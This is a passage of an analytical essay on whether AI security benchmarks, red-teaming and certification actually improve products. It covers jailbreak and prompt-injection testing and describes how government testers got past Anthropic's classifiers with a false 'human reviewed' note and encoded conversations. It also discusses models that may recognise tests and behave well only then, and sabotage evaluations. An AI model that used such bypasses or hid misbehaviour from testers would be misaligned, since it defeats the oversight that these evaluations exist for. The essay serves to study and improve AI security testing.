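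Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study whose graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. Testers should therefore publish the grader's error rates separately for each system. Few do, and the single accuracy figure usually published wouldn't reveal the problem.

Adaptive attacks make grading harder because the attacking program searches for anything that raises its score. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed the researchers nothing useful about the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand, and human judges settled disputed results in the competition.

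Grading is easier for some prompt injections than for jailbreaks. Kurakin and colleagues didn't need a language model to decide whether an attack had worked, because their software could check whether the agent had used the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the right details. Jailbreak testers have to judge whether a long answer about chemistry would help someone, and even experts can disagree about that. A standard for agents could therefore be scored more reliably than the jailbreak benchmarks from MLCommons and FAR.AI, at least when the attack is meant to cause a specific action.

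### The model or the product

Many tests examine a model alone, although customers use it inside a product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections around Gemini, and MLCommons tested open-weight models without the filters a commercial service normally adds. Testing this way makes sense for improving the model, but the results can mislead someone who wants to know whether an office assistant is safe to buy.

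Suppose a model obeys hidden instructions in 10% of test emails, and a filter removes 90% of malicious emails before the model reads them. If the filter is equally good at catching the emails that would have fooled the model, attacks on the whole product succeed about 1% of the time, and a test of the model alone would overstate the risk tenfold. But an adaptive attacker looks for emails that get past both the filter and the model. Nasr and colleagues found such attacks even against several protections combined, so multiplying the two rates can greatly underestimate the risk.

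A test of the model alone can also understate the risk. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot depended partly on how the application handled links and images, which no test of the model would have covered.

The risk of attack also depends on how people use a product. Ma and colleagues sorted users' requests by how much they left open. Some requests named both the action and its details, such as an amount to pay. Others named the action but left the details to a document, and the most open ones left the action to the document too. Attacks succeeded far more often on the most open requests, perhaps because the agent is then supposed to take instructions from the document. People who delegate work to an assistant seldom spell out every step, so a benchmark of precise requests would underestimate the risk in ordinary use.

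### What governments learned by testing together

Governments have responded to some of these problems by running the same tests side by side. The third joint exercise of the international measurement network, NAAIMES, covered AI agents. Testing bodies from eight countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, took part with the European Commission. They looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Their main aim was to improve how evaluators run such tests, so the exercise is more useful to people designing a standard than to anyone choosing an agent.

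The network's best-practice document of July 2026 gives outside evaluators advice based on its members' work. NAAIMES recommends that they adjust their prompts and settings on one set of test items and report results only from another, much as CAISI set some office tasks aside. It also asks them to run each item several times, report the uncertainty in their results, compare automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample, and record whether the model's safeguards were on or off. Evaluators who followed this advice would avoid many of the faults that Bean and colleagues found.

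The document also warns that automation can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. In security, testers might count refusals for this reason, even though a refusal rate gives little idea of how long a determined attacker would need to succeed.

The document covers neither red teaming nor tests of agents, although it notes that much of its advice applies to agent tests. It leaves open whether a version of a test that uses less computing power counts as good practice, and what an evaluator with little money should do first. It also offers no established way to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

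An evaluator who cuts a test from 1,000 attempts to 100 to save money can prove less with the result. If no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. That is a large difference for an assistant that reads thousands of emails from strangers.

### Whether adaptive tests can be standardised

If fixed attacks are too weak, a standard could instead specify an attacking program that writes new attacks for each product. The standard would also set the number of queries the program makes and the information it receives. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to work like this. Anyone can run it, and it can incorporate new kinds of attack as researchers discover them.

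The results of adaptive testing depend on how good the attacker is. *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded 28% of the time against PIGuard, well below the 71% that a better-informed attacker achieved on another model. Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers don't release their adaptive attackers, because criminals could use them. The only open one they could run had a very low success rate, even against the previous generation of models. A standard that relied on it could give the same false assurance that critics expect from fixed tests.

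An adaptive attack may also fail because of its own weaknesses rather than the strength of the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training models to resist prompt injection, tested that method against a published adaptive attack. In most set-ups, no attempt earned any reward, so the attacking program had nothing to learn from. A less careful company could have reported this as a perfect score, but the paper does not count it as evidence of robustness and claims only that the method resists fixed attacks.

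Stronger attackers will also make old scores obsolete. A product that resisted 90% of attacks in one year might resist 60% the next without having changed. To keep results comparable, testers would have to run each new attacker on older products too. This would add to the cost of testing, which is already higher than with a fixed benchmark.

### Whether an incomplete test can still rank systems

Supporters of fixed tests can concede most of this and still defend the tests. A buyer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is harder to break, not exactly how often each would fail. A test that understates every product's weakness could still rank the products correctly.

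FAR.AI's leaderboard provides some evidence that standard tests measure what attackers can do. Timm and colleagues found that random and expert-chosen attacks exposed the same weak points in the two poorly defended models, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

Both sets of attacks came from the same collection of 67 techniques, though, and neither adapted to the target. The result therefore shows that one static test can predict another built from the same techniques, but not whether a static test can predict what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

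Nasr and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. With no added defence, the fixed attack put four models in the same order as the adaptive one, apart from a tie:

| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 35% | 100% |

The fixed-attack results ranked the models in the right order but were badly wrong about how much they differed in security. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection, looked seven times as secure as the original under fixed attack but barely more secure under adaptive attack. A company that paid more for the trained version because of the fixed-attack result would have wasted most of its money.

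Defences were harder to rank than models. The rank correlation between fixed and adaptive results, calculated from the seven defences in the earlier table and the undefended model, is about 0.8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 on Llama 3.3 and 0.3 on MetaSecAlign. These values are imprecise because each comparison has only eight items. The fixed results did identify PIGuard as the best defence, or joint best, on all three models. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed results couldn't be used to rank defences because they were all 0%, while the adaptive results ranged from 47% to 81%.

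Rankings of defences can also change with the choice of benchmark. *PIArena* (2026), a platform that tests many defences on several benchmarks, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others. A ranking from a single benchmark may therefore reflect the tasks its designers chose.

Fixed tests are most reliable for products that are easy to break. They lose their value when attack success rates are near 0%. Many of the strongest models now score in that range on older attacks, and customers with the most to lose would want to choose among those models.

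## Whether developers fix the weakness or only improve the score

An attack success rate near 0% can mean that a developer has repaired a weakness, or only that it has blocked the attacks in the test. An office assistant that can no longer send files to strangers is safer whatever a hidden instruction tells it to do. If it only blocks the testers' wording, the same instruction may still work when phrased differently.

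The best evidence that developers fix underlying weaknesses comes from government testers who designed attacks for particular products. There is much less evidence that shared standards lead to such fixes.

### What the US and UK institutes found in 2025

In July 2025, red teamers from CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and browse websites for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two conventional software flaws the red teamers found. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections, until CAISI combined them with an agent-hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business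 day.

From May to August 2025, red teamers from the UK's AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI corrected settings that had let harmful inputs or outputs past its moderation, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some filters. AISI then attacked the new version. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and eventually banned the account.

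OpenAI used a set of jailbreaks that AISI had found both to improve its monitors and to measure the improvement, so a better score on that set would prove little by itself. AISI's later attempts are stronger evidence because its testers were free to try other attacks.

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to detect and block jailbreaks. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several ways government testers got past them. The testers could bypass the filters entirely by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, a weakness Anthropic patched. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the filters didn't detect them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than just blocking that encoding. This is the clearest example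 in either company's account of a developer choosing to fix the underlying weakness.

All these results came from testing tailored to each product. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. Anthropic gave both institutes a list of known weaknesses and showed them its filters' scores during their attacks. A standard could require this kind of access, but no fixed list of attacks would have produced CAISI's exploit, which depended on how one product's software fitted together.

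The companies wrote these accounts themselves, and neither gives an attack success rate measured after the repairs. NIST, CAISI's parent body, credits the work with "concrete security improvements" but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. AISI's opinion that OpenAI's safeguards became much stronger carries more weight because AISI itself tried to break them.

FAR.AI has started making similar disclosures as part of a shared standard. Before publishing their leaderboard, Timm and colleagues gave frontier developers an unredacted version of the results and sent the affected companies transcripts of successful attacks. Their planned retests at each major release could show how the companies used this information. The disappearance of biological jailbreaks between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 can't have been a response to the published ranking, because Grok 4.5 was available for testing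 before the ranking appeared.

### How long an expert needs to break a model

If developers are repairing weaknesses, skilled attackers should need longer to find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system. The later system required a new jailbreak, and the work took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

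The institute does not name the two systems, and the comparison covers only biology, one of the fields that developers defend most heavily. The UK government's announcement describes the improvement as "between model generations", which makes it sound more general than it is. AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and progress was much slower to appear outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher (Davies, 2025), gives jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

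Results from 2026 suggest that cyber safeguards have become harder to break too:

| System | Field | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system in the Trends Report | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later system in the Trends Report | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Model described by Davies, 2025 | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Model described by Davies, 2025 | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
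| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5. That jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The result for the next model comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI worked to block every jailbreak that AISI reported before the release, and AISI expects more testing to reveal similar ones.

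These times don't form a clean trend, because the models, fields and testers' access differ. AISI's attackers also gain experience, so the defences could improve even if the time stayed constant. The times are still useful, because an attacker who must work for hours and invent a new method has to be more skilled and determined than one who can copy a prompt from a forum.

AISI found that the effort a company had put into its safeguards mattered most to how hard its models were to attack. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). A standard would therefore help if it got companies to put more effort into safeguards. The 40-fold gain doesn't show that a standard had this effect, because AISI attributes the gain to extra layers of protection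 and faster repair of jailbreaks and doesn't trace either to a standard.

Whether a fix reaches users also depends on how the model is distributed. A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

### How correct results for one model can disagree

Three tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave very different impressions of its security.

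OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. With the safeguards running, the jailbroken model completed 10% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the model completed none with the same jailbreak. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among its 1,500 combinations, but AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, including some that let the model carry out long hacking tasks.

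All three results can be correct. OpenAI's 0% applies to one attack that the company had already studied and defended against. FAR.AI used attacks that did not adapt to the model. AISI's testers adapted their attacks, and they could see OpenAI's exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the filters had caught. A real attacker would not have that information and would probably need longer. AISI also tested safeguards that OpenAI was still changing, while FAR.AI tested the released product.

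Prompt injection scores for the next major model also improved by different amounts on different tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of injection attempts its models resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means attack success fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, which used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

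The two tests count attempts differently, but that explains little of the gap. If Gray Swan's attempts were independent, its figures would imply success rates of about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI trains its models to resist an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also uses GPT-Red in the internal test, so Astra had already been trained against the kind of attacker it faced there. The outside result suggests that much of this resistance carried over to attacks that people wrote, but less than the internal score implies.

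### An experiment with written security requirements

The cases above concern testing. Many standards also include requirements, which a company could adopt without ever testing its product by attacking it. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) tested directly whether stating security requirements leads to more secure results, but did so for code written by AI.

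Farinha had Anthropic's Claude models write programs with and without a set of requirements. A search tool selected the requirements that seemed relevant to each task, such as checking outside input or keeping technical details out of error messages. It had no information about which weaknesses the benchmark would check, and it supplied no example code. The model, task and scoring method stayed the same, so any difference should come from the requirements.

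The experiment used 59 short programming tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the results. The share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Twenty-three tasks went from failing to passing and three went from passing to failing, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of programs that passed every functional test fell from 42.4% to 33.9%. Farinha had chosen in advance to use the share of programs that were both secure and fully functional as the main measure. That share rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

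BaxBench runs real exploits against complete web applications. Among the applications that worked correctly, the share that resisted every exploit rose from 65% to 86%. This sounds like a large gain, but the counts show how it came about:

| Instructions given to the model | Working applications, of 28 | Working and secure, of 28 | Share of working applications that were secure |
|---|---|---|---|
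| No security instructions | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Security requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| A list of the weaknesses being tested | 27 | 23 | 85% |

With the requirements, only one more application was both working and secure. The percentage rose mainly because fewer applications worked, and Farinha calculated it only from those that did. Among applications that the exploits could fully test both with and without the requirements, four were insecure only without them and none were insecure only with them. That difference favours the requirements, but it is too small to rule out chance.

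Some of the lost function came from the benchmark itself, which gave lower scores for sensible security measures. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to log in with "pass1". Another would not start with the short secret key that the benchmark supplied. The code written to the requirements also contained protections that no test checked. Sixteen of its 28 files limited how many requests a user could make or how much computing power they could use, compared with none in the other two groups.

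The last row of the table shows the effect of knowing the test. When the model received a list of the weaknesses that BaxBench would check, it produced 23 working and secure applications, five more than with the general requirements. It also passed a test involving a malicious text pattern that the other versions failed, because the list named that weakness and the general requirements omitted it. These repairs do make a company's code safer. But the applications written from the list rarely had the extra protections, so their higher score probably overstates their advantage against an attacker who tries attacks the benchmark doesn't test.

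In DualGauge, programs written to the requirements often contained comments naming the requirement they were meant to satisfy. In two of 371 security verdicts, the judge's stated reason for passing the code was such a comment. In two tasks, the judge passed the code on every security test based on reading it, though the code had never run. These errors were too few to explain the overall gain, but a company could cause them deliberately.

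The experiment is limited because Farinha wrote the requirements, outside experts have not reviewed them, and each run used one model and one attempt per task. Most importantly, insecure code is a different problem from an insecure AI system. Programmers know how to prevent most of the flaws that these benchmarks check, and a model can often write the safe version when told to. But nobody has a complete method for meeting a requirement to "resist prompt injection". Farinha's results therefore support precise requirements for the software around a model more than requirements for the model's own behaviour.

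### Ways to improve a score alone

Evidence from outside security shows how a developer can raise a score without improving the product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people choose between answers from two unnamed models. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that training on Arena data could improve a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. The Arena's organisers disputed parts of the analysis.

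Developers could make security scores look better through selective publication too. Suppose a developer prepares ten equally secure versions of a model, each vulnerable to 10% of attacks, and tests each version with 100 attacks. By chance alone, attacks on the best-scoring version would succeed about 6% of the time on average. The developer could publish that figure without lying or improving anything. FAR.AI avoids this by choosing which models to test and running the tests itself, so a developer can't submit only its best attempt. A standard that lets companies test their own models would have to require them to register every attempt in advance.

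AISI found that a model's capability barely predicts its robustness to attack, which suggests that better jailbreak results usually reflect something other than a smarter model. An earlier criticism of safety benchmarks therefore applies less well to security. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, showed that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress in safety.

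Developers can also exaggerate an improvement through the attacks they choose, even by accident. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacks, 100 work on the old model, 100 work on the new model, and 50 work on both. The models are equally secure. But if developers test only the 100 attacks that work on the old model, the attacks' success rate will be 100% against the old model and 50% against the new one, making the new model appear twice as secure.

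OpenAI's fixed jailbreak test for Astra has some of this problem. The company used attacking programs to write prompts meant to break earlier GPT models, and it warns that those models are therefore expected to score lower. Astra's high refusal rate is still informative, but the gap between Astra and its predecessors isn't a fair measure of improvement. Testers could correct for this by also writing attacks against the new model and trying them on the old one.

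The simplest way to improve a score is to block the test's exact prompts. Timm and colleagues expected developers to do this with jailbreaks that had spread widely online, so they mostly rewrote public attacks instead of copying them. They kept each attack's basic trick, such as asking the model to fill gaps in an invented technical manual, but changed its presentation. Hundreds of these combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is consistent with narrow patches leaving the underlying weakness in place, but Timm and colleagues did not run the original prompts for comparison.

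### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes how AISI and Apollo Research checked for this awareness. In AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage safety research, it showed awareness of being tested in 3.2% of ordinary runs and 9% of runs where sabotage had already begun. In Apollo's separate tests of deception and sabotage, the model mentioned a possible test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

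The lower figure may not be an improvement. A model that stops mentioning tests may no longer detect them, or it may still detect them without writing this down. In one of Apollo's assessments, the model was also completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of the samples in which it seemed to recognise a test.

These tests measured what a model does on its own initiative, which is where recognizing a test matters most. A model inclined to break rules could behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. Jailbreak tests are less exposed to this. If a model refuses a strange message because it looks suspicious, it should also refuse the same message from a criminal, as long as it can't tell the criminal from a tester.

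Tests of prompt injection in AI agents often take place in invented offices with made-up colleagues and an easily found secret to steal. A model that recognizes these signs of a test may resist an instruction it would obey in a real mailbox. The assistant that withstood more than 6,000 hostile emails had noted in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise, so its success may be weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use. Protections outside the model are largely unaffected, because a rule that blocks emails to strangers works the same way in a test as in real use.

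More realistic tests should make it harder for developers to improve the score without fixing the weakness. OpenAI estimated how often Astra would overstep its instructions by giving it more than 54,000 tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' use of a coding assistant. Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Security testers could similarly place hidden instructions in copies of real mailboxes, with the mailbox owners' permission.

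### Hidden items, new attacks and repeated tests

OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test from an attacking program it had not used to generate training data, to check that Astra had not just learned particular attacks. Astra also did better than earlier models against other unfamiliar attackers that could change their approach during a conversation. OpenAI treats this as promising evidence that the training works on new attacks. But OpenAI chose both the training and the test, so a test by an outside body using its own hidden attacks would be stronger evidence.

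Hidden attacks are most useful when testers compare them with public ones. Suppose an old model fails against 40% of the attacks in a public set and 40% of those in a hidden set. Its successor fails against 2% of the public attacks and 30% of the hidden ones. The new model improved by 38 percentage points on the public set, but by only 10 on attacks the developer hadn't seen. Without the old model's results on both sets, testers couldn't tell whether the new model did worse on the hidden attacks just because they were harder.

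OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models had reached the maximum score. For its web-browsing agent, OpenAI uses an automated attacker to search continuously for new injections that work on the live product, and it says it expects to keep working on prompt injection for years. Finding new attacks doesn't guarantee that a developer will fix the underlying weakness, since the developer could block each attack separately.

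The system card for Astra has some of the best published evidence on whether repairs extend beyond one attack. OpenAI tried its collection of old cyber jailbreaks on the new model, and none led to a working exploit in its benchmark. Systematic variations of those attacks also failed, which suggests that the company had done more than block particular wordings. But when OpenAI used automated attackers to search for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing.

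Four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find some. The firms may have had less information or tested after OpenAI made its repairs. In either case, a standard that accepted only the firms' result would have missed the jailbreaks OpenAI's testers found.

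Repeated tests can also reveal when a repair weakens. In OpenAI's test of requests for severe biological harm, the share of safe answers from the model itself fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 99.8% for Astra. OpenAI noticed the decline and released GPT-5.6 anyway, with additional protection from filters and monitors around the model. The retest created no obligation to restore the earlier level first. A standard could require this, provided that testers can verify the final product, which AISI could not do for GPT-5.5.

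## Whether certificates separate secure products from insecure ones

Most customers can't test a product's security themselves, so they rely on certificates. A certificate is useful to them if secure products earn it more often than insecure ones. This can happen even if certification makes no product more secure, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. That is enough to help customers, but a government that makes certification compulsory also needs it to improve security.

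AI certificates are too new for anyone to have tracked certified products over many years. Certification schemes for office networks, online shops, websites and computer chips have longer records, though each only partly resembles AI certification.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to protect organisations from common internet attacks. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, recalls that government specialists had investigated attacks on several large organisations. They judged that one or more of five basic controls would have stopped the attackers:

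- Firewalls let the internet reach only the services that need it.
- Secure configuration removes unnecessary features and unsafe settings.
- User access control gives each person only the access their job requires.
- Malware protection stops harmful or untrusted software from running.
- Security updates fix known flaws once a repair exists.

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself, its board signs off the answers and an outside body checks them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year. In the twelve months to February 2024, 31,294 organisations earned the basic certificate, and about a third of them also had Plus, according to the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), a study for the UK's science and technology department (DSIT).

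The security minister, Feryal Clark, said in October 2024 that the government could "now prove" the Cyber Essentials scheme worked. As evidence, Clark cited insurance data in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim. The government's overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, repeats the figure and adds that the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats". DSIT's evaluation is more cautious, noting that the scheme does not address advanced, targeted attacks.

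Anne W explains that the 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with certification. Neither Anne W nor Clark gives the number of claims or describes the uncertified organisations in the comparison. DSIT quotes an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, from 2022 data comparing organisations with the same insurance policy. Differences in cover therefore can't explain the 80% figure, but other differences between the organisations could.

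Claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents. IASME, which runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that the free policy pays at most £25,000 and excludes money stolen electronically. A firm that was covered automatically may also forget that it is insured. If the uncertified firms chose and paid for their insurance, they may have been more likely to claim after the same kind of attack.

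### How selection alone can produce such a figure

Suppose 500 firms are careful and 500 are careless. Each year, 2% of the careful firms and 10% of the careless ones have an incident. Certification doesn't affect a firm's security, but 80% of the careful firms get certified and only 20% of the careless ones do.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 400, with 8 incidents | 100, with 2 incidents |
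| Careless firms | 100, with 10 incidents | 400, with 40 incidents |
| All firms | 500, with 18 incidents | 500, with 42 incidents |
| Incident rate | 3.6% | 8.4% |

Certified firms have 57% fewer incidents, although certification did not make them more secure. A customer who picks a certified supplier still lowers its risk, because certified firms are more likely to be careful. But if the government forced all 1,000 firms to certify, the overall incident rate would stay at 6%, and customers could no longer use the certificate to identify careful firms.

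Selection can also exaggerate a real benefit. If certification halved each firm's risk in this example, certified firms would have an incident rate of 1.8%, 79% below the uncertified rate. An observer who attributed the whole difference to certification would overestimate its effect.

A 92% difference is harder to explain by selection alone. Even if every careful firm certified and no careless firm did, careless firms would need to have incidents 12.5 times as often as careful ones. That gap is large enough that the controls may well account for part of the difference, and so may the way firms make claims. The published figure doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

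Because take-up is low, organisations that certify could easily differ from those that don't. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024. By DSIT's figures for 2023, the scheme had reached about 31% of large private businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Many organisations also have a commercial motive for certifying. Of the certificate holders DSIT surveyed, 35% first certified mainly because a government contract required it.

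### What the government's evaluation compared

For the 2024 evaluation, a contractor surveyed 606 organisations with current or lapsed certificates and 516 that had never held one. It asked about their awareness, confidence and security practices, but did not compare how often attackers had succeeded against the two groups. DSIT explains that attacks may be infrequent and victims may be reluctant to disclose them.

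Some 82% of certificate holders were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 76% had taken further security measures. But organisations that had never been certified reported similarly high confidence in their understanding of security, which DSIT puts down to probable overconfidence. Certificate holders may be overconfident too, so their confidence is weak evidence that they are secure.

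The two groups may also have differed from the start. The contractor adjusted the results for size and location, but did not match organisations on other characteristics, such as how much they already spent on security. Certificate holders thought they would very likely have adopted the controls anyway. If they were right, much of the difference between the groups came from selection.

Clark also said that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. The evaluation provides little support for this claim. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed a reduction in incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

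The evidence for the controls themselves is better. In a 2015 study cited by DSIT, Such and colleagues found that the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, none were mitigated. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized businesses, the controls fully mitigated 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly mitigated another 29%. These results show how well the controls work when a company applies them properly, but not how many certificate holders apply them. That gap matters most for the basic certificate, which relies on self-assessment.

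DSIT's survey also gives a reason to doubt more general certificates. It included 53 organisations that were certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company could also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which takes a similar approach to managing AI, and still lack basic protections.

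The evidence for these controls also applies to the ordinary software around an AI model. For example, access control limits what an AI office assistant can leak after an attacker hijacks it. Nobody has a comparable list of fixes for prompt injection itself, so AI certifiers can't get the same results just by checking that a company has applied known fixes.

### Payment-card scanners that certified a vulnerable shop

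Researchers can get around the selection problem by submitting a product whose flaws they already know. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, did this with the security standard that card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require online shops to meet. Most shops show that they comply through a questionnaire and a remote scan every three months, though larger merchants may also need an on-site audit.

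The team built a working online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. The standard requires a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass. The team ordered scans from six services, repaired only what each one required, and had the shop rescanned until it passed.

| Scanner | Price | Approved by the card industry's council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when it certified the shop |
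|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4, which share a scanning system | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. None of them detected that the shop sent sensitive information without encryption or that attackers could insert database commands through its login pages. Scanners 1 and 4 gave identical results at very different prices, so price was a poor guide too.

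The scanners missed many flaws, a problem that better technology might solve. But they also passed flaws they had found, which better detection would not prevent. All six detected that the shop's database was reachable from the internet, yet only two required a repair, even though the rules make such exposure an automatic failure.

Certification can also require pointless work. Scanner 2, the most effective of the six, wrongly reported a database flaw in the shop's currency menu, and the team had to change harmless code to pass.

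The experiment also found that certification made the shop more secure in every case, though the amount depended heavily on the certifier. The changes Scanner 2 required removed 22 of the 29 detectable flaws, while those Scanner 3 required removed only four, and someone who saw only the certificates could not have told the resulting shops apart.

Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites with a tool designed not to disrupt them. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was a failure to check that scripts loaded from elsewhere had not changed. More immediately dangerous flaws were rarer. About 14% of sites did not redirect visitors to an encrypted connection, and none had a database open with a default password.

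The survey of real sites is weaker evidence than the planted-flaw experiment. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but could not confirm this. The survey suggests that many insecure sites get certified, but because it had no comparison group of uncertified sites, it cannot show whether certified sites are more secure.

An AI certifier faces a harder task than these scanners did. The planted flaws were well known, had written pass rules and did not change during the scan, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a hidden instruction. Researchers could test AI certifiers the same way, by submitting an assistant with known weaknesses and recording which remained when it passed.

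### Seals that attracted less trustworthy websites

Selection can also make certified firms the less secure group. In the example of the 1,000 firms, suppose that 80% of the careless firms certify and only 20% of the careful ones do, perhaps because careless firms need the reassurance more. The incident figures for certified and uncertified firms then swap, so certified firms have more than twice as many incidents.

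*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found that websites with privacy seals from the company TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than uncertified sites. The paper used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose software visited about half a million popular websites, signed up for emails, installed downloads and looked for spam, spyware and scams. By that measure, 50 of 924 TRUSTe-certified sites (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites.

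A certificate is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition, since about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had one, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites. The pattern held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

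The seal's record seems to have worsened over time. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that held it in January 2006. Edelman suggests that a certifier can build a reputation with good early members and then profit from admitting worse ones before customers notice. He had to judge the early members by their behavior years later, so the trend is less certain than the comparison with uncertified sites.

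TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Even if both statements are true, they don't contradict Edelman, because a certifier can turn away its worst applicants and still have members who are worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't measure what the seal covered. A site could follow an honest privacy policy and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that customers read the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

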